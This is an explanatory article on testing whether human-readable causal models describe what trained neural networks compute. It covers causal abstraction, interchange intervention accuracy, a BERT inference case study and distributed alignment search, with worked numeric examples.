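# Testing whether human-interpretable causal models describe what trained neural networks compute

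## Neural networks, causal models and what it means for one to abstract the other

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control the arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples, and a large network has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, but doing so reveals very little about how it reaches an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into something people can follow. In one of its methods, a researcher guesses that the network follows a small procedure written in human terms, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and tests whether the network gets its answers that way. If the guess is right, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

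The larger question behind such tests is whether an AI that predicts the world well does so using concepts that people would recognise, and how anyone could check.

Planetary motion is a convenient test case because physics has two human accounts of the same orbits. Kepler described them as ellipses, and Newton derived them from a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect (an R², the share of variation explained, above 0.9999). They then trained it further on examples of the force acting on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formulas made no physical sense and differed across five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the fitted force was the cosine of a cosine of one body's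 mass and did not depend on distance. This is only indirect evidence about what the network computed when predicting positions, because it comes from how the network adapted to a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the internals of similar networks instead. They varied how many past positions each network received and used probes, small models trained to read a quantity off a network's internals. In a network that received two positions, probes could read the force with an R² of about 0.999. In one that received a hundred, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, but the force was still readable in the Keplerian network, with an R² of about 0.9. Perhaps that network uses an imprecise version of the force, or perhaps the force is only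 correlated with other quantities that it does use. As Vafa and colleagues point out, when several descriptions of the same situation are all readable, a probe cannot show which one the network is using. Finding that out requires a different kind of experiment.

### Activations, tokens and directions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each activation belongs to a unit, or neuron, and the neurons are arranged in layers. A typical neuron takes a weighted sum of activations from the previous layer and applies a simple fixed function to it, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

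Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream for each one. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final state. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare the stream to an addressable memory, because the components that move information between tokens read from and write to small parts of it.

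Those parts need not be single neurons. If a layer has two neurons whose activations on some input are (3, 1), these numbers are the coordinates of a point in a plane. Reading the point along the horizontal axis gives the first neuron's value, 3. Reading it along a slanted direction such as (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, a value neither neuron has by itself. A subspace consists of all linear combinations of one or more directions. A vector with thousands of entries has room for many directions, and Millière and Buckner describe the usual finding that a network spreads a concept over many neurons and one neuron takes part in several concepts.

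### Causal models and interventions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. For example, a model for adding three digits has inputs X, Y and Z. Two intermediate variables have the mechanisms S = X + Y and W = Z, which carries the third digit forward, and the output is T = S + W. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while all other variables are held fixed.

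Intervening on a variable replaces its mechanism with a constant and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), the model gives S = 3 and T = 6. Setting S to 9 changes T to 12, while X and Y stay at 1 and 2. Intervening therefore differs from observing, since someone who observes S = 9 can infer that X and Y add up to 9, but setting S to 9 gives no information about them. The effect runs only from S to T, so setting T to 12 leaves S at 3.

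Intervening on a network's input alone can reveal a mismatch between the network and the world. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) uses a benchmark of simulated solar systems in which planets do not pull on one another. Adding a planet to a system left the target planet's true orbit unchanged, but the trained predictors changed their forecasts. For one predictor, the mean squared error rose from 0.66 to 5.04 square astronomical units (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), about as large as the error from forecasting that the planet stays where it is. The forecast therefore depends on something irrelevant to the orbit, but an experiment on inputs cannot show where in the network this dependence arises.

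To study what happens inside a neural network, we can treat the network itself as a very large causal model. Each neuron is a variable that takes real-number values, and its mechanism is the weighted sum and fixed function described above. This model describes the network exactly, whereas climate scientists and economists use detailed causal models to estimate a reality they cannot fully observe. As *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes, the detailed model of a neural network is perfectly known, and an experimenter can set any activation to any value and rerun the rest of the network. We still lack a description of the network that a person can understand.

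### When a small model abstracts a large one

A high-level causal model H is a causal abstraction of a low-level model L when, for some translation between them, intervening on L and then translating the result into H's terms always gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out on H.

The translation has two parts. A map τ (tau) takes a complete set of low-level values to a set of high-level values, and a map ω (omega) takes low-level interventions to high-level ones. Write L(i) for all the values that L settles on under the intervention i, and likewise for H. The condition is then

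τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Many low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart, and the condition does not apply to them.

Network A, simplified from a network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the equation. It takes three digits x, y and z, and has three hidden units, h1 = x + y, h2 = z and h3 = x + y. Its output is h1 + h2, and h3 has no outgoing connection. The proposed translation maps h1 to S, h2 to W and the output to T, and ignores h3. If we run network A on (1, 2, 3) with h1 set to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, and translating gives S = 9, W = 3, T = 12. If we translate the intervention first, "set h1 to 9" becomes "set S to 9", and the causal model under that intervention gives the same values. The results also agree for other digits and other interventions, so the adding procedure is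 a causal abstraction of network A.

This is a case of constructive abstraction, the form of abstraction that researchers first applied to neural networks. Each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups don't overlap, and a leftover group holds the low-level variables with no high-level counterpart. The map τ computes each high-level variable's value from its own group, so the value of S depends only on S's neurons.

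Groups usually contain more than one neuron. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network for a task they call hierarchical equality, which is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious procedure is to check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second does, and compare the two answers. Four neurons in the network's first hidden layer represent the first answer, and the other four represent the second. The equation held in every case when a program checked all combinations of inputs and permitted interventions, including over half a million cases in which the program set both intermediate answers at once.

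Geiger and colleagues also prove that any such grouping breaks down into three steps: dropping the neurons in the leftover group, then merging each remaining group into one variable, and finally merging values, so that a whole range of activations counts as "true". The last step decides how fine-grained the high-level concepts are. They borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird learns to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, because it would have pecked at scarlet too, so the value that makes the difference is "red". Similarly, a network in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer can have a sparse, tree-shaped abstraction, because a connection between two groups matters at the high level only if it changes a high-level value.

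The equation must hold for every intervention, which is seldom true for a trained network, so in practice researchers report the share of interventions for which the outputs match.

### Readable is not the same as used

Network B, also from the 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues, gives the right sum for every input, as network A does. Its first unit is also identical to network A's.

| | Network A | Network B |
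|---|---|---|
| h1 | x + y | x + y |
| h2 | z | x + y + z |
| h3 | x + y | z |
| Output | h1 + h2 | h2 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) with h1 set to 9 | 12 | 6 |

A probe on h1 recovers x + y without error in both networks, and only the intervention in the last row distinguishes the networks. In network B, the probe's success is not evidence of how the network adds, because h1 has no effect on the output. No other unit in network B corresponds to S either. Only h2 affects the output, and once h2 is fixed, the output no longer varies with z. In the causal model, the output still varies with z after S is fixed.

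Millière and Buckner use an analogy to illustrate why decoding information from a system does not show that the system represents it. If someone threw block letters into a pond, one might work out the word from the ripples with good enough equipment, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories place on representation, of which an ordinary probe tests only the first. The activation must carry information about the feature; it must influence behaviour in a way that fits the task; and it must be capable of being wrong, as when it encodes "plural" for a singular noun and the network picks the wrong verb form.

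Network B is contrived, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case for a language model in *Parasite Features*. In their thought experiment, they add a neuron that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. They say that real models often contain directions that separate inputs by such a feature without anyone having planted them, though these directions are less cleanly cut off from the output than the invented neuron.

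Experiments also show this gap. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Part of the task is to work out how the sentences' object phrases relate. Using probes, the researchers could read that relation from nearly every location they tried. But when they replaced the activations at a location with those from another input, BERT's answer changed as their causal model predicted at only a few locations. A negative result at one location is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network may use a second copy of the relation elsewhere, but the difference between the probing and replacement results is large.

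The same kind of experiment would address the puzzle about the Keplerian network. Researchers would change the part of its activations from which the force can be read, then check whether the next predicted position shifts as Newton's law requires.

### Concepts that share neurons

A test for constructive abstraction will fail even for a correct hypothesis if the network spreads concepts over shared neurons, because no division of the neurons into separate groups will isolate a concept. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers generally consider the assumption of separate neurons too strong. In an example from the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues, two neurons store two yes-or-no values, a and b, but with the axes rotated by 20 degrees, so that the first neuron holds about 0.94a + 0.34b and the second about 0.94b − 0.34a. Overwriting either neuron disturbs both values. Rotating the axes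 back gives each value its own direction, so one can change either value without affecting the other.

The remedy is to let a high-level variable correspond to a direction or a subspace instead of a set of neurons. The test then applies far more widely, but it is also easier to pass. In network B, the difference h2 − h3 always equals x + y. If a researcher assigns S to that difference and sets it to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), holding h3 at 3, then h2 must become 12. The output also becomes 12, as the causal model predicts, even though network B adds all three digits in one step and never uses x + y as an intermediate result.

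## How an interchange intervention test is built and run

Setting h1 to 9 in network A was easy because that unit stores the sum of the first two digits as an ordinary number. A trained network might store 9 as a pattern across hundreds of activations, and nobody knows the pattern in advance, so an interchange intervention copies it from another run. The researcher runs the network on an input whose first two digits add up to 9, records the activations at the chosen location, and inserts them while the network processes a different input.

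### From hypothesis to swap

In the 2021 paper behind networks A and B, Geiger and colleagues divide the test into three stages. The researcher first writes a causal model of the task, which for three digits is S = X + Y, W = Z and T = S + W. The second stage is an alignment map, which assigns each variable a location in the network. The digits and the total correspond to the network's inputs and output, but S and W could be anywhere, so the researcher lists candidate locations and tests each one. In the third stage, the researcher performs the swap.

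The base input is (1, 2, 3), with answer 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with answer 15. On the source, S is 4 + 5 = 9. If the causal model runs on the base with S replaced by 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the source, records the activations at the location proposed for S, and runs the network on the base with those activations substituted at the same location. If the location plays the role of S, the network's answer changes from 6 to 12. This happens for h1 in network A, but in network B the answer stays at 6.

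The predicted answer, 12, differs from both the base's answer, 6, and the source's, 15. A swap at a location with no influence on the output would leave the answer at 6, and a swap at a location that holds the finished total would change it to 15. A swap at the location for W should give 3 + 6 = 9, which also differs from the base's and source's answers.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat whatever activations a location has on an input as the value that the causal model's variable has on that input, so the researcher never has to work out how the network encodes 9. Several patterns can count as 9, because the inputs (4, 5, 6), (3, 6, 0) and (9, 0, 2) all have S = 9 and the network may store something slightly different for each. For the hypothesis to hold, all three patterns must have the same effect when inserted into the same base. The hypothesis fails if one pattern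 would have to count as two values, for instance because the network stores the same activations for sums of 9 and 10.

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source for each variable. If the network and the causal model agree on every pair for both S and W, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the causal model is a constructive abstraction of the network. The swaps establish a slightly weaker relation, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* calls interchange abstraction, because they insert only values that arise on real inputs. For example, no two digits add up to 25, so no swap can test how the network behaves when S is set to 25.

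### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. Write L(b ← s) for the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, and H(b ← s) for the causal model's output after the matching swap. For a set of n pairs, the formula is

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[L(b ← s) = H(b ← s)]

where the sum runs over the pairs and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. Only final outputs enter the formula.

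IIA can distinguish between networks that behave identically. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the measure, describes a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers correctly on all four combinations. The causal model has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of these combinations, for a total of 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the causal model's in 6 of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. One training update designed to align the network with the causal model raised the IIA to 100% without changing any of the network's four answers.

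The score also depends on which pairs are tested. Eight of those 32 swaps use the same input as base and source. Such a swap changes nothing, so a network that answers correctly always passes it. Without these eight, the IIA falls to 18/24, or 75%. Geiger and colleagues point out that if every pair used the same input twice, IIA would be the network's ordinary accuracy. Their definition therefore includes a probability distribution over interventions, and an IIA is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs.

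Definitions of success also vary. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, count a pair as a success only if the outputs match for every variable in the causal model, which is stricter than averaging over variables. Under either definition, a perfect score applies only to the interventions tested. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), which defends the method, states that at 100% the causal model is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed, and adds that such scores are uncommon in practice.

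### Choosing pairs that separate rival causal models

The base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) cannot distinguish the original hypothesis from one in which the network adds the last two digits first. Under that alternative, the location holds Y + Z, which is 11 on the source. Inserting it into the base gives 1 + 11 = 12, the same answer that the original hypothesis predicts. The answers match because each source digit is 3 larger than the corresponding base digit, so replacing any two digits raises the total by 6.

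*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with the base (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7). This pair has a milder form of the same problem. Swapping X + Z gives 10 + 2 = 12, but swapping X + Y and swapping Y + Z both give 20, because the first and third digits of the source are each 1 smaller than those of the base. If the source is (2, 9, 7) instead, swapping X + Y gives 11 + 8 = 19, swapping Y + Z gives 4 + 16 = 20, and swapping X + Z gives 9 + 2 = 11, so one run is enough to tell the three hypotheses apart.

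With yes-or-no answers, pairs that separate hypotheses are harder to find, because there are only two possible outputs. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 12 layers, on a task with three true-or-false facts, o1, o2 and o3. Each fact says whether two particular tokens in the input match or differ, and the correct answer is (o1 and o2) or o3. By the rules of logic, this always equals (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3). A network could therefore follow either procedure:

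- "AND-first" works out whether o1 and o2 are both true, then combines the result with o3.
- "OR-first" works out whether o1 or o3 is true, does the same for o2 or o3, and requires both.

The two procedures give the same answer on all eight inputs, so ordinary testing cannot show which one the network uses. A swap can distinguish them because they have different intermediate variables. Suppose a researcher has found a location in the network that might hold "o1 and o2" if the network is AND-first, or "o1 or o3" if it is OR-first. The table lists the predictions for four pairs, with T for true and F for false.

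| Source (o1, o2, o3) | Base (o1, o2, o3) | Source's own answer | Base's own answer | AND-first predicts | OR-first predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T, F | F, T, F | T | F | T | T |
| T, T, F | F, F, F | T | F | T | F |
| F, F, T | T, T, F | T | T | F | T |
| T, F, F | F, T, F | F | F | F | T |

With the source (T, T, F), both intermediate variables are true. Inserting "true" into the base (F, T, F) gives True under both procedures. AND-first needs only one true part. OR-first needs both, and its other part, "o2 or o3", is also true because o2 is true in the base. This pair therefore can't show which procedure the network follows. With the base (F, F, F), AND-first still gives True, but OR-first gives False because "o2 or o3" is now false.

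Even this pair leaves some doubt. If the network answers False, AND-first is wrong about the location, but OR-first may be wrong too, because the base's answer is already False and swapping a location with no influence would leave it unchanged. If the network answers True, the location might hold the source's final answer. The last two rows remove both doubts. In each, the source and the base have the same answer, and one procedure predicts that the swap will produce the opposite answer, which could not happen if the location had no influence or held the source's final answer.

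Geiger and colleagues use a base and source of this kind in the hierarchical equality task, where the answer is True if two pairs of shapes are both matching or both mismatched. The base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Each contains one matching pair and one mismatched pair, so the correct answer for both is False. Replacing the base's result for the first pair with the source's makes both pairs count as mismatched, and the answer becomes True.

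Choosing pairs at random wastes many runs. In the logic task, the procedures make different predictions for only 20 of the 64 ways to pair the eight inputs. A perfectly OR-first network would therefore match AND-first's predictions on the other 44 pairs, giving the wrong hypothesis an IIA of 69%. Li and colleagues concluded that their trained network is AND-first.

Researchers can also start with the output they want and construct the pair of inputs from it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) does this for networks that read a sequence of symbols and then reproduce it. The target might be b, d, a, c. The researchers select some positions at random, say the first and third. They make the base by replacing the target's symbols at those positions with random ones, and the source by replacing the symbols at all the other positions.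 If the network stores each position separately, copying its representations of the first and third positions from the source into the base should make it produce the target, which matches neither input.

A benchmark that compares many methods has to test them all on the same pairs of base and source inputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the source for every base in advance because the choice of source largely defines the task. In its multiple-choice questions, for example, some sources change the symbols that label the answers and others change the order of the answers. These two changes would affect a location that stores the correct answer's position differently from one that stores its label.

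The search for informative pairs has a general counterpart in the theory of causal models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that make the same predictions when nobody intervenes. It works out which interventions are guaranteed to reveal a difference between them, and how small a change to the system can still reveal one.

### Inputs the network gets right

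A causal model of a task always gives the correct answer, but a network sometimes makes mistakes. If the network gets the base input wrong before any swap, its output after the swap may differ from the causal model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Li and colleagues therefore keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a mismatch counts against the interpretation. In their logic task, this removed few inputs because the network answered 99.7% of test inputs correctly.

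The filter matters more for a less accurate network. A high IIA then describes only how the network works when it succeeds, and the causal model cannot account for the network's errors. A network that answers half of its inputs correctly could have a perfect IIA on that half while doing something different on the rest.

### What counts as a chance score

A location with no influence on the output can have an IIA as high as 80% on some sets of pairs. Intervening on it leaves the base's answer unchanged, so it passes whenever the causal model predicts no change. In network B, h1 has no influence on the output. When tested as the location of S on all pairs of three-digit inputs, it passes only if the first two digits of the source have the same sum as those of the base, which is true for 6.7% of pairs. If the task were only to say whether the total is odd or even, such a location would pass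 half the time.

The logic task has a much higher baseline. The following table shows how locations would score if a researcher tested each as the place where the network stores "o1 and o2". The middle column covers all 64 pairs, and the last covers the 12 pairs for which AND-first predicts that the swap changes the base's answer.

| What the location holds | IIA, all 64 pairs | IIA, 12 pairs with a predicted change |
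|---|---|---|
| "o1 and o2", in an AND-first network | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing that affects the output | 81% | 0% |
| The network's finished answer | 63% | 75% |
| "o1 or o3", in an OR-first network | 69% | 33% |

Across all pairs, an inert location scores higher than two locations that influence the output. This is because o3 is true in half of the bases, which makes the answer True regardless of "o1 and o2", and in most of the remaining pairs the variable has the same value in the source and the base.

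If the test uses only pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed answer, an inert location, where a swap never affects the answer, scores zero. But when there are only two possible answers, any swap that reliably flips the answer scores 100%, whatever information the location holds. The test should therefore also include pairs for which the hypothesis predicts no change. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, an inert location and a swap that always flips the answer both score 50%.

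The baseline also varies between variables of the same causal model. Li and colleagues tested a location as the place where the network stores its final answer and found that it scored about 0.78, which they call clearly above chance. An inert location would score about 0.53 in that test if the inputs are evenly spread over the eight cases. In the test for "o1 and o2", an inert location would score 0.81, so a score of 0.78 would be slightly below the baseline.

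### An early case study: natural-language inference

Geiger and colleagues (2021) also used swaps to study the BERT network they had trained on natural-language inference. In this task, the network is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies their relation as "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral".

The examples came from the Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI) dataset. A program generates its sentences from templates, with quantifiers such as "every" and "not every", negations, adjectives and adverbs. One premise is "every baker eats no bread", and its hypothesis is "no angry baker eats no bread". They contradict each other because the premise means that no baker eats any bread, and the hypothesis means that every angry baker eats some. Filler tokens take the place of missing words, so each word of the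 premise lines up with a counterpart in the hypothesis.

MQNLI suited the method because the program that labels its examples is itself a causal model. The program follows a system of rules called natural logic, arranged as a tree. The lowest nodes compare single words of the premise with their counterparts in the hypothesis, and each higher node combines the results into a relation between longer phrases. For example, one node combines the relation between two adjectives with the relation between two nouns to find that "odd idea" is narrower than "idea". The top node gives the relation between the whole sentences.

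#### The networks

Geiger and colleagues trained two networks on the hardest version of the dataset, whose training set contains only the minimum a simple symbolic program would need to solve the test examples. One was BERT, which had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The other was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, and it started from random weights. Both learned the training examples almost perfectly (99.99% accuracy for BERT and 99.42% for the BiLSTM), but on new examples BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%.

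Earlier researchers had built a network around the tree, and it reached 80.2%. BERT did better with no tree in its design, but it needed its earlier training on text and scored about 49% without it. The question was whether BERT had learned on its own to work through something like the tree.

In training, the networks learned to predict the relation between every pair of matching phrases in the tree, as well as between whole sentences. This makes a positive answer less surprising, because BERT was trained on the intermediate steps, though nothing forced it to use them when it compared whole sentences.

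#### The search and the swaps

The researchers tested 13 nodes of the tree separately. For each node, they wrote a smaller causal model with one intermediate variable, the relation at that node, which the model computes and then uses to find the final answer. They then looked for an activation vector in BERT that plays the same role as this variable. Any vector could have been the right one, so they limited the search to dozens per node. These were mainly the vectors in BERT's 12 layers above the words that the node compares and above the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundaries between sentences.

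A simplified example from the paper shows what a swap should do. The base pairs "some happy baker" with "no baker", which is a contradiction because every happy baker is a baker. The source pairs "every happy person" with "some happy baker", which is an entailment. The premise's noun phrase is narrower than the hypothesis's in the base and broader in the source. Replacing the base's noun-phrase relation with the source's removes the contradiction, because some people may do something that no baker does. The predicted answer is then "neutral", which differs from the answers to both the base and the source.

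For each node and location, the researchers ran swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 sampled examples, about a million in total. They used only examples that the network had labelled correctly.

#### Counting successes

IIA did not exist yet, so the researchers measured success by treating each example as a point and joining two points if the swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. They then looked for the largest clique, a group in which every point is joined to every other. Within a clique, IIA is 100%, so the causal model fully abstracts the network on those examples. The researchers also required at least one swap in the clique to have a predicted answer different from the base's own, to rule out locations with no influence.

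For each node, the table shows the size of the largest clique at the best location found, as a share of the 1,000 examples.

| Relation between the premise's and the hypothesis's … | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Predicates, including negation | 11.8% | 0.9% |
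| Verbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Verb phrases | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Object nouns | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Adverbs | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Object quantifiers | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| Subject adjectives | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The clearest result was for the object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". The best location was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object. On 383 of the 1,000 examples, BERT appears to combine the two adjectives and two nouns at that location into a relation between the phrases, then use that relation in its final answer.

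These percentages can't be read as IIA scores. A clique of 383 examples accounts for only about 15% of the ordered pairs among 1,000, and swaps outside it may succeed or fail. Requiring only one swap with a predicted change is also a weak requirement, since the causal model could predict no change for nearly all the other swaps in a clique. Each figure is also the best of many locations, which favours locations that scored well by chance. The BiLSTM's figures help check these concerns, because the researchers calculated them in the same way and none exceeds 2.5%. They are only a rough baseline, since the BiLSTM differs from BERT in design, training and accuracy.

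The researchers also compared the object noun phrase model with alternatives that changed which words feed into the intermediate variable. Each alternative either left out one or two of the four words or added a fifth from elsewhere in the sentences. All of them gave smaller cliques. Some were far smaller, down to 8.8%, but the one that added the premise's subject noun reached 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer than the original model. That gap is too small to rule out that the subject noun plays a part.

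#### Why "partially"

Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially" realises the structure of the natural logic model. They sampled only examples that BERT had answered correctly. The causal model holds in full on fewer than two in five of these for the best node and fewer than one in eight for most nodes, which leaves unexplained how BERT reached its other correct answers.

The nodes were also tested one at a time, and each has its own clique. The 383 examples for the object noun phrases need not overlap with the 214 for negation. The results therefore show that BERT computes and uses some of the tree's intermediate relations on some sentences, but not that it works through the whole tree on any single sentence.

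Part of the shortfall may arise because the researchers searched only over whole activation vectors, each above one token. If a vector also holds information about other words, the swap copies that information into the base too, and the answer can change for reasons unrelated to the node. Later researchers addressed this by swapping only selected directions within a vector.

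## Distributed alignment search: finding variables spread across many neurons

Swapping neurons can make a correct causal model look wrong. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a network small enough to check by hand. To fix the problem, they propose distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to swap instead of swapping individual neurons.

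The network receives two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and works out "p and q". It has two neurons, whose weights rotate the input by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs h1 + h2 − 1.8 and answers True if this is above 0. The output is 0.08 when both inputs are true and −0.52 or lower otherwise, so the network always answers correctly.

The causal model stores p in one variable and q in another, then checks whether both are true. Suppose a researcher assigns p to neuron 1 and q to neuron 2, and tests neuron 1 with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). The causal model takes p from the source and q from the base. Both are true, so it predicts True. In the network, neuron 1 changes from −0.34 to 0.60 while neuron 2 stays at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs False. The results differ because neuron 1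 also holds part of q, and because the swap doesn't change the part of p in neuron 2.

This failure is easy to miss. It is the only one among the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so the faulty alignment map still has an IIA of 94% for p.

Undoing the rotation before the swap solves the problem. The combination 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 equals p, and 0.94h2 − 0.34h1 equals q. In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) again, and replacing its first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28. The network's output is then 0.08, which corresponds to True, as the causal model predicts.

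### How the search works

In this small network, anyone can read the angle off the weights. In a layer with hundreds of neurons nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS finds one by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. It repeatedly makes small changes to a set of adjustable numbers to reduce an error. Each step works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations at the chosen layer.
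2. Multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
3. In the rotated base vector, replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the output with the causal model's output after the matching swap, and adjust R to bring the two closer.

The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed throughout.

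A causal model with k variables needs k subspaces, and one intervention can swap several of them, each from its own source. Write n(b) for the layer's activations on the base b, and n(s₁) to n(s_k) for its activations on the sources. The new activations are

n* = R⁻¹( P₀ R n(b) + P₁ R n(s₁) + … + P_k R n(s_k) )

where P_j keeps the coordinates of subspace j and sets all others to zero. Subspace 0 holds whatever the intervention leaves alone, so it keeps the base's values.

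The error that gradient descent reduces, called the loss, is

Loss(R) = − Σ log p_R( H(b ← s₁, …, s_k) )

The sum runs over the training examples. H(b ← s₁, …, s_k) is the causal model's answer after the swap, and p_R is the probability the network gives that answer after the matching swap. An example adds about 0.01 to the loss if this probability is 99%, and 0.69 if it is 50%.

R must be orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles and cannot stretch some directions to give them more influence. Because the subspaces are perpendicular, swapping the values in one leaves the others unchanged. Geiger and colleagues note that any reversible, differentiable function could replace R, and later researchers have tried non-linear ones.

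Researchers still have to choose the layer and the size of each subspace. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, describes choosing the size by exhaustive search, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the sizes too. Gradient descent makes the rest of the search feasible. Testing every way to pick 16 neurons out of 32 would mean checking about 600 million sets, whereas Geiger and colleagues trained one rotation for a layer of that size in about eight minutes.

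IIA only counts whether the network's top answer is the one the causal model predicts, while the loss keeps falling as the network's confidence in that answer grows. In the two-neuron network, copying both neurons from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) gives an output of 0.08. Swapping only a direction tilted 12.5 degrees from p towards q gives 0.15, because the part left out would have lowered the output by 0.07. Training DAS on this pair alone would favor the tilted direction, even though that direction mixes p with q and gives wrong answers on other pairs.

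The same thing happens in language models. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Just before the output, copying only a single direction learned with the usual loss moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation vector. Across their tasks, most of this excess disappeared when they changed the loss to target the effect of copying the whole vector. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction isolates a concept.

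### Comparing pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects. In the hand-built network for this task, each comparison had its own four neurons, but a trained network need not keep the comparisons separate. The team trained a three-layer network on the task, representing each object as a vector of random numbers. The network answered perfectly even on objects it had never encountered, so it could not have memorised them.

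The experiment compared three causal models that all solve the task. The first makes both comparisons and then compares the results. The second has only the first comparison as an intermediate variable and does the rest in one step. The third stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer, using eight directions per variable. It also gives the first-layer scores of two methods that swap whole neurons.

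| Intermediate variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Brute-force search, layer 1 | Nearest neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance IIA is about 0.50 here, both for a location that has no influence and for one that holds only the finished answer. In the first layer, DAS found a rotation in which the two comparisons occupy separate subspaces and every swap has the predicted effect. With only one direction for each comparison, the IIA was still 0.88.

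The "nearest neurons" column shows the result of replacing each learned direction with the neuron closest to it. This map scores 0.73, which beats the brute-force search only because the search was limited to groups of neighbouring neurons. The search's score of 0.60 therefore understates what swapping neurons can achieve. *MIB* provides better evidence that rotations help. It found that DAS located variables more accurately than a method that selects individual neurons, though selecting neurons was a strong baseline. However, DAS had an advantage as the only method in that comparison that learns its directions from the causal model's predictions.

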